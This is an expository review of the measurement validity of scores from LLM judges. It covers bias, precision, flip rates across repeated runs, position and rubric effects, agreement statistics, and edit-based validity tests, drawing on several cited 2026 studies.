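# Measurement validity of LLM-judged scores: when a result is stable enough to report

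## What is measured when a language model grades another?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the outputs of other AI systems, called candidates. Developers use LLM judges for outputs that have no answer key, such as essays, summaries and replies to customers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after 2023, when the paper introducing the MT-Bench benchmark reported that a GPT-4 judge agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes such scores as part of the case for many recent model releases and training methods.

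A score that one language model gives another is a measurement, and the judge is the instrument. A reader needs to know what the judge responds to and how stable its scores are before using "model X scores 8.7" to support a statement about model X.

### Grading formats

Suppose a language model judges two answers to the question "Why does ice float?" Answer A says that ice is lighter than water. Answer B says that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time and returns a number, perhaps 5 out of 10 for A. A pairwise judge reads both answers together and returns "A", "B" or "tie". With a rubric of several dimensions, the judge returns a separate score for each, so A might get 3 out of 5 for factual accuracy, 1 for completeness and 5 for clarity.

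MT-Bench uses the pointwise format, with scores from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, is pairwise. The judge compares each candidate's answer with one from a fixed older model. Ayyagari turns those verdicts into a win rate by counting a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, then averaging.

Pairwise and pointwise grading measure different things, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dear Algo*. A 70% win rate shows that a candidate usually beat the reference model, but not whether either was good. Pointwise averages can miss differences between candidates, since two can both average 9 even when readers clearly prefer one.

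### The judge configuration

The instrument is the judge model together with its setup. Wang and colleagues attach validation to the whole combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. Decoding settings control how the model picks each next word; one of them, temperature, sets how much chance enters the choice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on an identical input at a rate of 13.3% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. Either figure is incomplete if it is reported as a property of GPT-4o-mini alone.

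Score extraction, the step that turns the judge's text into a verdict, is also part of what is measured. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's responses yielded no verdict because the text ran past its length limit and lost the last line, which contained the verdict. Forcing the response into a fixed schema eliminated almost all of these failures. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 between the first round and the last. But their program recorded any unreadable first-round response as a vote for A and didn't log how often that happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from the parser, and finding out how much would require running the experiment again.

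Validation should cover the whole judge configuration, meaning the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and score extraction. Evidence about one configuration does not necessarily apply to another that uses the same model.

### Target quality, proxy score and ground truth

The target quality is the property a claim is about, such as correctness or harmfulness. The judge's number is a proxy score that stands in for the target quality. Ground truth is the set of labels that evaluators accept as correct when they check the judge. These labels usually come from people.

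Wang and colleagues, who work on a feature of Meta's Threads that lets users steer their feed in plain language, are unusually careful to keep the three separate. Their target quality is whether a post fits what the user asked for. The full version of their system filled 7.73 of every 20 slots with posts that the judge scored at 0.8 or higher, against 6.61 for a simpler version. They call this measure "judge-qualified yield" and do not present it as relevance as judged by people. They assessed that in a separate audit, in which human labels confirmed 94.4% of the posts that the judge had put in its "Relevant" category. The audit covered the judge's three-way label, whereas the yield depends on a cut-off on a continuous score, so the 94.4% figure does not apply to the yield.

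The ground truth in that audit was not very reliable, because the first raters agreed unanimously on only 118 of the 300 pairs, and one more rating per pair settled 178 of the other 182.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided fallible labels by constructing answers whose correct counts were known. For each of 15 science questions, Zhu wrote a checklist of ten claims, then assembled short answers that each contained a random subset of them. Decoy sentences on the same sub-topic replaced many of the omitted claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then marked each claim as present or absent, giving ten readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers. The proxy score is the judge's count of the claims present, and the ground truth is the count in Zhu's record. If the target quality is how well an answer explains the science, even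 a perfectly accurate count is only a proxy, since an answer can contain all ten claims in an order that makes them hard to follow.

### Reliability, validity and the metrologist's terms

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement under repetition, while validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the target quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives two testable conditions for validity. The verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the target quality, and it must change when a small edit does affect that quality. For example, rephrasing B's answer about ice should not affect its score, but replacing "less dense" with "denser" should change it.

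The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines bias as the estimate of a systematic error in measurement. For an instrument, NPL India, a national measurement laboratory, defines it as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value. Zhu's judge was biased upwards, counting 0.46 claims too many per answer on average. It marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present and missed only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly all of its errors raised the count. Its counts still correlated with the true ones at 0.92, so a high correlation does not rule out bias.

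JCGM defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements of the same object agree under stated conditions. Suppose a judge counts the claims in an answer that contains six. A judge that returns 7 on every run has good precision but a bias of one. A judge that returns 5, 7, 6, 7 and 5 has poor precision, but its scores average to six, so it has no bias. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of the scatter but not the bias.

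JCGM defines resolution as the smallest change in a quantity that visibly changes the reading. On Zhu's checklist, the smallest change is one claim, so a half-made point counts fully or not at all. A scale can also lose resolution at its ends. Ayyagari's main judge gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves very little room to score one good answer above another.

Calibration, as JCGM defines it, has two steps. The first relates known values to the instrument's readings, and the second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a result. Zhu's judge reads 0.46 too high on average, but subtracting 0.46 from every score would be a mistake because the judge errs mostly on absent claims, so its bias depends on how many are absent. At the measured rates, an answer with two of the ten claims gains about 0.8 on average, and an answer with all ten gains nothing. A sound correction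 has to use the judge's two error rates (described in diagnostic testing by sensitivity and specificity) instead of one average offset.

Reliability can also be expressed as a coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, that gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored. The coefficient therefore depends on how much those things differ as well as on the instrument. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, the same as Haiku's, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no checklists, ranged from 0.01 for answers of equal underlying quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly checks a judge's consistency before its agreement with people, but it also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign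 that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this level shifts with the spread of the samples. The objection looks right, because the paper's coefficient is also a ratio that includes that spread.

### Five kinds of claim

Published claims that rest on judge scores come in at least five kinds, and evidence that suffices for one can be useless for another.

| Claim | Example | What has to be shown |
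|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | "A's answers contain six of the ten points on average" | The judge's bias on answers like A's |
| Difference between two candidates | "A makes one point more than B" | Similar errors on A and B, and a gap larger than the noise |
| Rank | "A is third of ten" | Gaps to the neighbours that would survive new prompts and new runs |
| Crossing of a threshold | "This answer passes, with at least six points" | Error rates close to the pass mark |
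| Change over time | "A has gained a point since spring" | The same judge configuration on both dates, or a measured link between the two |

An absolute score includes all of the judge's bias. Ayyagari found that average scores on MT-Bench differed by about two points out of ten depending on which judge graded them.

Comparing two candidates cancels the judge's bias fully if the bias is the same constant offset for both. With error rates like those of Zhu's judge, the bias cancels only in part. A candidate that truly averages eight claims would score about 8.2 and one that averages five would score about 5.5, so a true gap of 3 shrinks to 2.7. The order of the candidates stays correct as long as the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when evaluators correct both scores with one set of error rates that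 does not hold for both candidates, the comparison can favor the wrong candidate with high apparent confidence.

Ranking candidates requires more evidence than establishing a single difference, because a ranking depends on every gap between neighbours. For Ayyagari's main judge, four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in a table of ten candidates were statistically indistinguishable, depending on the benchmark. Candidates that the evidence does not separate can share a rank as a tie class.

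When scores are used to pass or fail answers, errors near the pass mark matter more than the average error. Zhu compared the judge's pass-or-fail decisions with the true ones at several pass marks. The decisions matched for 96.1% of answers when the pass mark was four claims, and for 90.0% when it was six. Six is nearer the middle of the distribution, so more answers are within one misjudged claim of the pass mark. Because the judge's scores are biased upward, most of its wrong decisions pass answers that should fail.

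Claims of change over time fail most easily when the judge has been upgraded between measurements. Yang and colleagues note that a score can change while the candidate's responses stay fixed, because the evaluator is different. Given the two-point spread between judges on MT-Bench, carelessly replacing the judge could produce a larger apparent improvement than most new models bring.

### Intervals, kappa and tau

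A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the simplest version is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Yang and colleagues use a refinement, the Wilson interval, which is more accurate when p is near 0 or 1. Their best judge on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, chose correctly 90.0% of the time, with an interval from 86.8% to 92.5%. On another dataset, with only 200 items, the best judge was correct 68.0% of the time, with an interval from 61.2% to 74.1%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items because n is under the square root.

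The word "independent" matters a great deal in that definition. Zhu's judge produced 1,800 verdicts with an error rate of 4.72%, for which the simple formula would give a range of roughly 3.7% to 5.7%. But the errors cluster on certain questions, and Zhu's interval, computed by resampling whole questions, is more than twice as wide, from 2.6% to 6.9%. Intervals of this kind also don't account for bias, so a judge that scores too high will, with enough items, produce a very narrow range around the wrong value.

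A reliability coefficient can also be converted into an error bar. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability). In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90 give a standard error of 1.58 points, or a 95% range of about ±3.2 points. That range is too wide to reliably separate leading models that are one point apart on a leaderboard.

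For categorical verdicts, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If two graders each pass 80% of items, by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_e is 68%. If they agree on 85% of items, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each grader passed half the items, and 0.17 if each passed 90%.

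In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can hardly explain all of it. Chance agreement would have to reach about 71%, far more than three roughly balanced labels (A, B and tie) can produce. Their raw agreement figure excludes the items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the gap.

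Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same candidates. Take every pair of candidates and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, C, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, D. Without ties, C + D is the total number of pairs N, and

τ = (C − D) / N = 1 − 2D/N

so the share of pairs in opposite order, D/N, equals (1 − τ)/2. Identical rankings give 1 and exact reversals give −1. Ayyagari ranked ten candidates, which make 45 pairs, with two successive versions of Claude Sonnet as judge and got a tau of 0.78 on Arena-Hard. The formula gives 11% of pairs, or about five of the 45, in opposite order. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges tau fell to between 0.42 and 0.64, which sounds like moderate agreement and means that 18% to 29% of the pairs changed places. (Ayyagari uses tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties, so the conversion is exact only where none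 occur.) Tau also gives every swapped pair the same weight, whether the two candidates stood a hair apart or at opposite ends of the table.

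## Does the same judge return the same verdict twice?

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most probable next word, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs. Many evaluators therefore fix the judge's version, set the temperature to zero and treat the verdicts as repeatable. Ayyagari tested this assumption by running four judges ten times each on the same set of answers. Ten candidate models had each answered every prompt once, and these answers stayed fixed, so any change between runs came from the judging. The material included Arena-Hard, with 5,000 comparisons per run (500 prompts for each of ten candidates), and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of similar design with 805 prompts and 8,050 comparisons per run.

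### Flip rates at temperature zero

The flip rate is how often the judge's verdict on an identical input changes between runs. For each comparison, Ayyagari takes every pair of runs and calculates the share with different verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the judge prefers the candidate in seven runs and the reference model in three, 21 of the 45 pairs (7 × 3) disagree, a flip rate of 47%. The benchmark's flip rate is the average over all comparisons.

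For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, the flip rate was 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in only 12.5% of comparisons, and within that group the flip rate was about 40%. The corresponding figures for AlpacaEval 2 were 13.5% and 39%.

The 40% flip rate is a poor guide to a judge's quality. A comparison with one dissenting run in ten has a flip rate of 20%, and an evenly split one has a rate of 56%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 41%. All four judges had flip rates between 34% and 40% on the two pairwise benchmarks, but the number of comparisons on which a judge's verdict changed between runs differed by a factor of about 40.

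| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Top sets that changed between runs (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% | Top five, in 36–56% of run pairs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | Top three, in 51–62%; top five, in 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 14.7% | Top five, in 53% |

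The MT-Bench column shows how often the higher-scoring of two candidates on a question changed. The ranges in the last column come from different ways of breaking exact ties. Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less steady on MT-Bench, so a flip rate from one grading format doesn't carry over to another. It may not carry over even within one benchmark. In Ayyagari's pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku had a flip rate of 2.9%, more than twenty times its rate in the main study. The pilot compared two Gemini models directly and took the verdict from free text, while the main study compared each candidate with an old reference model and required a structured reply. Either difference could account for the drop.

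Ayyagari did not isolate the causes of the instability. Rounding is one possible cause. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ. Other possible causes are differences between machines and, in models that send each input through only some of their components, routing that depends on the other requests.

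All four judges ran on one Google Cloud platform, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The basic finding probably does hold, because other papers report similar results. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed 2–9% of verdicts in similar tests, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a rate of 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero through OpenAI's own service. Ayyagari's rates may also be too low. A provider can store a reply and return it when the same request arrives again, and Ayyagari took no steps to prevent this, so some of Haiku's consistency could come from stored replies. Adding a random string to each prompt, as *Jagged Judges* does in one of its tests, should make the model compute a new reply, although it also changes the input slightly.

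Most of the noise averages out over a whole benchmark. None of the four judges changed its first-placed candidate, and no candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same candidates in all ten runs. The two Sonnet judges' top sets changed often, and even Haiku's changed because its fifth and sixth candidates were so close that a few flipped verdicts could swap them. They tied exactly in three of the ten runs. Similarly, on AlpacaEval 2, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of ten runs; their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%. A low flip rate therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking, since the size of the gaps between candidates matters just as much.

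### How many runs a verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* offers the most detailed evidence on repeated voting. Two OpenAI judges compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. The study defines the flip rate as the share of trials that disagree with the majority verdict, and the average was 13.6%. A 7–3 split counts as 30% under this definition and 47% under Ayyagari's, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Flip rates varied widely between questions, averaging 2.9% for fourteen of them and 23.6% for the other fifteen.

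The study then drew smaller random samples of trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. On average, three trials were needed to reach 90% and eleven to reach 95%. For the fifteen unstable questions, 15 trials were needed to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

Based on these results, the study recommends a minimum of 10 trials, with 20 for publication and 50 for high-stakes decisions such as a model release. The first two recommendations specify temperature zero, but the trial counts come from temperature 1, where verdicts flip far more often, so many items would need fewer trials at temperature zero. A more efficient approach, which the study also suggests, is to run five to ten trials on every comparison and then add more where the results are close.

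Some comparisons are too close to be worth settling by majority vote. If a judge prefers A in 60% of runs, it takes about 65 runs for the majority to favor A with 95% probability, but if it prefers A in 52% of runs, it takes about 1,700. In the second case, the near-even split is the useful result, and the evaluator should record that.

Ayyagari aims to describe the noise in a whole leaderboard, and so asks for at least five runs, fewer than *The Coin Flip Judge?* does. Five runs give little information about any one item. Even if all five agree, the 95% interval for the probability of the opposite verdict extends to roughly 45%.

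Average scores vary much less between runs than individual scores do. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 items per task in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration. Even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, individual scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. Those widths are small compared with the spread of scores across the benchmark's 39 models but similar to the usual gap between neighboring models, so they sensibly advise reading the rankings as broad tiers.

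### Why more runs help only so far

Suppose every item has a long-run score, the average that the judge would give it over endless re-runs. The score on any one run is this long-run score plus some run noise. When an evaluator averages k runs on each of n items, the variance of the mean has two parts:

Var(mean) = σ²_item / n + σ²_run / (nk)

The first part, item variance, reflects how much long-run scores differ from prompt to prompt. The second, run variance, reflects how much the judge's score for the same item changes between runs. Only the second part shrinks as k grows, because running the judge again on the same prompts gives no information about how the candidate would do on other prompts. (The formula assumes independent items and independent run noise.)

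If each verdict is a win (1) or a loss (0), the run variance is half of Ayyagari's flip rate. Gemini's 4.9% flip rate on Arena-Hard corresponds to a variance of about 0.025, and Sonnet 4.5's 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2 to about 0.05. Ties make the variance somewhat smaller, because a change from a win to a tie moves the score by only one half.

If a judge has a run variance of 0.05 and a candidate wins half of its comparisons, the total variance of a single verdict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which differences between items account for 0.20. The standard error, the square root of the variance of the mean, depends on the design.

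| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one run | 500 | 0.0224 |
| 500 items, ten runs | 5,000 | 0.0202 |
| 500 items, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0.0200 |
| 1,000 items, one run | 1,000 | 0.0158 |

Running the judge ten times on each item narrows the 95% interval from about ±4.4 percentage points to ±4.0. Doubling the number of items narrows it to ±3.1 with a fifth as many judge calls. Doubling the items also helps more when the judge is much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 45% of the variance in its 1-to-10 scores to differences between runs. At that noise level, ten runs would cut the standard error by 23%, and doubling the items would cut it by 29%.

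Adding an item has a cost, because someone has to write the prompt and every candidate has to answer it. With the variances in the table, judging each item twice is better value than judging it once only if preparing an item costs more than eight times as much as a judge call. Expert-written prompts easily exceed that, and evaluators who use an established benchmark usually can't add items at all. Re-runs are also worth more when two candidates answer the same prompts, because prompt difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, while run noise does not.

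If the claim is only about the 500 prompts in the benchmark, the item variance drops out, and averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 0.0100 to 0.0032. This explains how Gemini could reproduce its top sets perfectly while about half of the neighboring candidates remained statistically indistinguishable. When Ayyagari removed the run noise, the number of indistinguishable neighbors stayed the same in six of seven combinations of judge and benchmark.

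### Answer order and rubric wording

The formula leaves out bias, which re-runs do not reduce. A judge that always favors whichever answer comes first can have a flip rate of zero. To detect that preference, the evaluator has to change the order of the answers, which should not affect the verdict.

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders tests whether position affects its verdict. If the answer shown first wins both times, the verdict depends on position rather than on the answers. Ayyagari's pilot swapped the order of answers from two Gemini models, and the same model won overall in both orders. Haiku's flip rates were also almost identical, at 2.86% and 2.89%. But equal flip rates show only that the judge was equally steady in each order, and its verdicts on individual prompts could still have differed between orders. The two models also differed in strength, which can hide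 a position effect that would matter between more evenly matched models. The main study always put the reference answer first, so any preference for a position would have shifted the candidates' win rates without showing up in the re-runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of questions. That figure is hard to interpret because the study randomized the order of the answers, yet it uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. The judge may have preferred its own model's answers, as the study acknowledges. Because the order was random, some of the study's verdict flips may also come from position rather than noise between runs.

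The same study tested the effect of wording with two prompts meant to be equivalent, on ten questions with 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (two judges on ten questions). Chance alone would probably produce about one such change, judging by how closely 20-trial majorities matched the 50-trial ones, so most of the changes seem to come from the prompts. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the test changed more than the wording.

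Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, varied both the answer order and the rubric. Five open-weight judges (models whose parameters are public) compared the pairs of answers in LLMBar and 200 pairs from a similar dataset, LLMEval². They judged them in two orders and under three rubrics, six conditions in all. Under the standard rubric, the judge had to choose the better answer. Under the strict rubric, an answer with any material error was supposed to lose. Under the "evidence-first" rubric, the judge had to check facts and compliance with the instructions before choosing.

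A changed verdict under the strict rubric can be legitimate. One task asks for a password of eight characters, and one of the two answers has ten. A judge that overlooks this under the standard rubric and penalizes it under the strict one has responded to a real change in the criterion. Swapping the order of the answers is a cleaner test because it does not change the criterion.

Instead of counting verdicts, Ba and colleagues read off the probability that each judge assigned to answer A. They then modeled the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum:

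log-odds = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is the judges' shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is judge j's general leaning towards A. The effect of condition c has a part shared by all judges, δ_c, and a part specific to judge j, κ_jc. The same effect can change the verdict on a close item but not on a clear one. Suppose swapping the answers lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 0.8. A judge that gave A a probability of 0.95 would now give it about 0.90 and still choose A, but a judge that gave A 0.60 would now give it about 0.40 and choose the other answer.

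### The reliability of a single verdict

An average flip rate can't show which verdicts to distrust. Ba and colleagues give each verdict of a panel of judges a risk score that requires no human labels. It combines three signals: how evenly the panel's preference is divided, how uncertain the individual judges are or how far they depart from what the others' answers predict, and how much the probabilities move when the order or rubric changes. Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, and the risk is

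risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

On one LLMBar item, the panel chose the wrong answer by three votes to two. Its percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which give a risk of 0.79.

Ba and colleagues tested the score by measuring how often a wrong verdict received a higher risk than a correct one, where guessing would give 50%. The average over five benchmarks was 70%, against 67% for the best older measure. The gain was 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points on the three benchmarks that included changes of order or rubric, and less than one point on the other two. This suggests that testing for sensitivity adds useful information, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too, and two of the three with such changes had only 83 and 40 test items.

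The sensitivity signal is most useful when judges agree with each other. On one item from Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons with human preference labels, every judge on the panel chose A while the human label was B. The judges' probabilities moved so much when the answers swapped positions that the item ranked at the top for sensitivity, and its risk score was 0.97. A measure based on disagreement would have treated the verdict as safe.

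A verdict can also pass all of these checks and be wrong. On LLMBar, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 37% of items. Among the half of these verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 24% were wrong.

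## Is a consistent judge measuring the right thing?

A judge that passes every answer never changes its verdict, so its flip rate is zero at any temperature, in any answer order and under any wording of the rubric, but its verdicts carry no information. If human graders pass 90% of the answers, this judge also agrees with them 90% of the time. Kappa reveals the problem because it corrects for chance agreement, which is also 90% here, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.

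Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls such a judge "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid", and found small models that come close. Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters checked 49 responses against rules on matters such as transparency and data protection, answering four yes-or-no questions about each response. In an early format that asked for "true" (compliant) or "false" (violation), the models tended to answer "true" whatever the response contained. Sometimes a model correctly described a violation in its written reason but still answered "true". A later format put violations first and reduced this tendency, but Mistral 7B still matched only 51.5% of the expected answers, close to chance. Its score was the same when Dussert reversed or shuffled the questions.

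Re-running a judge can't show that it is valid. Evaluators can compare its verdicts with human labels, or they can edit answers in known ways and check whether the verdicts change. Both methods rely on people to decide which verdict is correct, and people often disagree.

### Agreement on preferences and on correctness

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, all at temperature zero. The judgments covered three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 pairs of answers with experts' preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with labels for objective correctness), and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

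On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, and chance agreement explains only about 7.5 points of its gap. Most of the rest is probably because the raw figure excludes human ties.

RewardBench has two balanced labels, so a raw agreement of p gives a kappa of roughly 2p − 1. The gap between the two is therefore roughly 1 − p, which is the judge's error rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 4.4% on RewardBench and a gap of 5.9 points. On a benchmark like this, the gap adds almost no information beyond the error rate.

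The differences between benchmarks matter more for validity. Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences on 84.1% of MT-Bench pairs, nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, Llama picked the correct answer 66.4% of the time and Gemini 96.4%, a gap far larger than sampling error on 350 items could produce. Llama's rank by kappa fell from 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Eleven judges moved at least four places between benchmarks, though some of those moves mean little because neighboring judges on MT-Bench were only 0.6 points apart on average. Validating a judge on preferences therefore doesn't show that it can recognize correct answers.

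### Stable verdicts that depend on answer order

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and measured test–retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability (0.992), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988). These two judges also had the largest position biases, 0.192 and 0.125 respectively. Position bias here is |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer in the first position and the judge sees every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge that never declares a tie scores zero.

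The bias figures are hard to reconcile with the flip rates in the same paper. Swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs. On every other pair, the same answer won in both orders, which gives each position one win. Even if the first position won both times on all the changed pairs, its share of wins would be about 59.5% (50% + 18.9%/2). That is a bias of 0.095, half the reported figure. Ties may explain the difference, because a "tie" verdict lowers P(A wins) even when the judge has no preference for a position.

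On JudgeBench, Qwen's test–retest reliability was 0.979, yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of items. If one answer is correct, a judge whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order, so Qwen's error rate averaged over both orders had to be at least 18%. GPT-4o-mini had a mild position bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on 38.0% of JudgeBench items after a swap. Average bias can be low despite such changes if the judge favors the first answer on some items and the second on others. For this reason, Norman and colleagues' proposed validation protocol requires a swap test as well as re-runs.

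### Edits that should change the verdict

A swap test checks only that a verdict stays the same when it should, and the judge that passes everything meets that condition perfectly. Jianlin Chen and colleagues, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also test whether the verdict changes when it should. They report two numbers for each judge:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the target quality

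R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters the target quality

A judge that always passes answers has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, so it does not distinguish them. R is meaningful only alongside S.

The target quality in the experiment is whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Take the sentence "In adults over 65, the drug may lower blood pressure." Changing "adults over 65" to "adults" widens the claim's scope, or the cases it covers. Changing "may lower" to "lowers" increases its strength, or how certain the effect is said to be. Moving "in adults over 65" to the end of the sentence changes neither scope nor strength.

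One language model made the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts were the same and only the intended feature had changed. Three people then decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off they chose for that judge so that S was at least 0.90.

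Averaged over the seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the surface edits (S = 0.945) and changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim excessive (R = 0.319).

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
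| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("markedly") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Surface | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | Surface | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Surface | 2.9% |

Overclaiming edits changed the judges' verdicts about six times as often as surface edits did, but the judges still missed most small overstatements. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. Part of that spread comes from the cut-offs, because Haiku's S was 0.917 and Llama's was 0.979. A more lenient requirement for S might have raised Llama's R. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

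Judges noticed 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a gap of 12.1 points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges noticed scope edits more often, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points and said in advance that they would count anything below 10 as a refutation.

The evidence for a general difference between scope and strength is weaker than that interval suggests. The interval comes from resampling sentences, so it applies only to these seven kinds of edit. The two groups also overlap, since judges noticed the removal of conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues tried a different grouping, which separates edits to explicit statements of scope from edits to words like "may" and "markedly". It explains slightly more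 of the variation. The individual rows of the table are more useful than either grouping for finding out what a judge overlooks.

The paper's abstract also reports that asking a model for accuracy moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but Chen and colleagues have not yet run that experiment.

### The validity of the edits

R is informative only if the edits change the correct verdict. In an early version of the study, Chen and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an edit had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks, each time on the grounds that the sentence had changed but the change didn't matter. A test built that way would contain only the overstatements that models already detect.

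Three human annotators made the decision in the final version. They labeled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two of them agreed on 85.2% of pairs on average. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim excessive, and Chen and colleagues discarded the other 42. Edits that presented one observation as a general property were confirmed least often, in only 26 of 45 cases, because the annotators often thought the claim had not changed.

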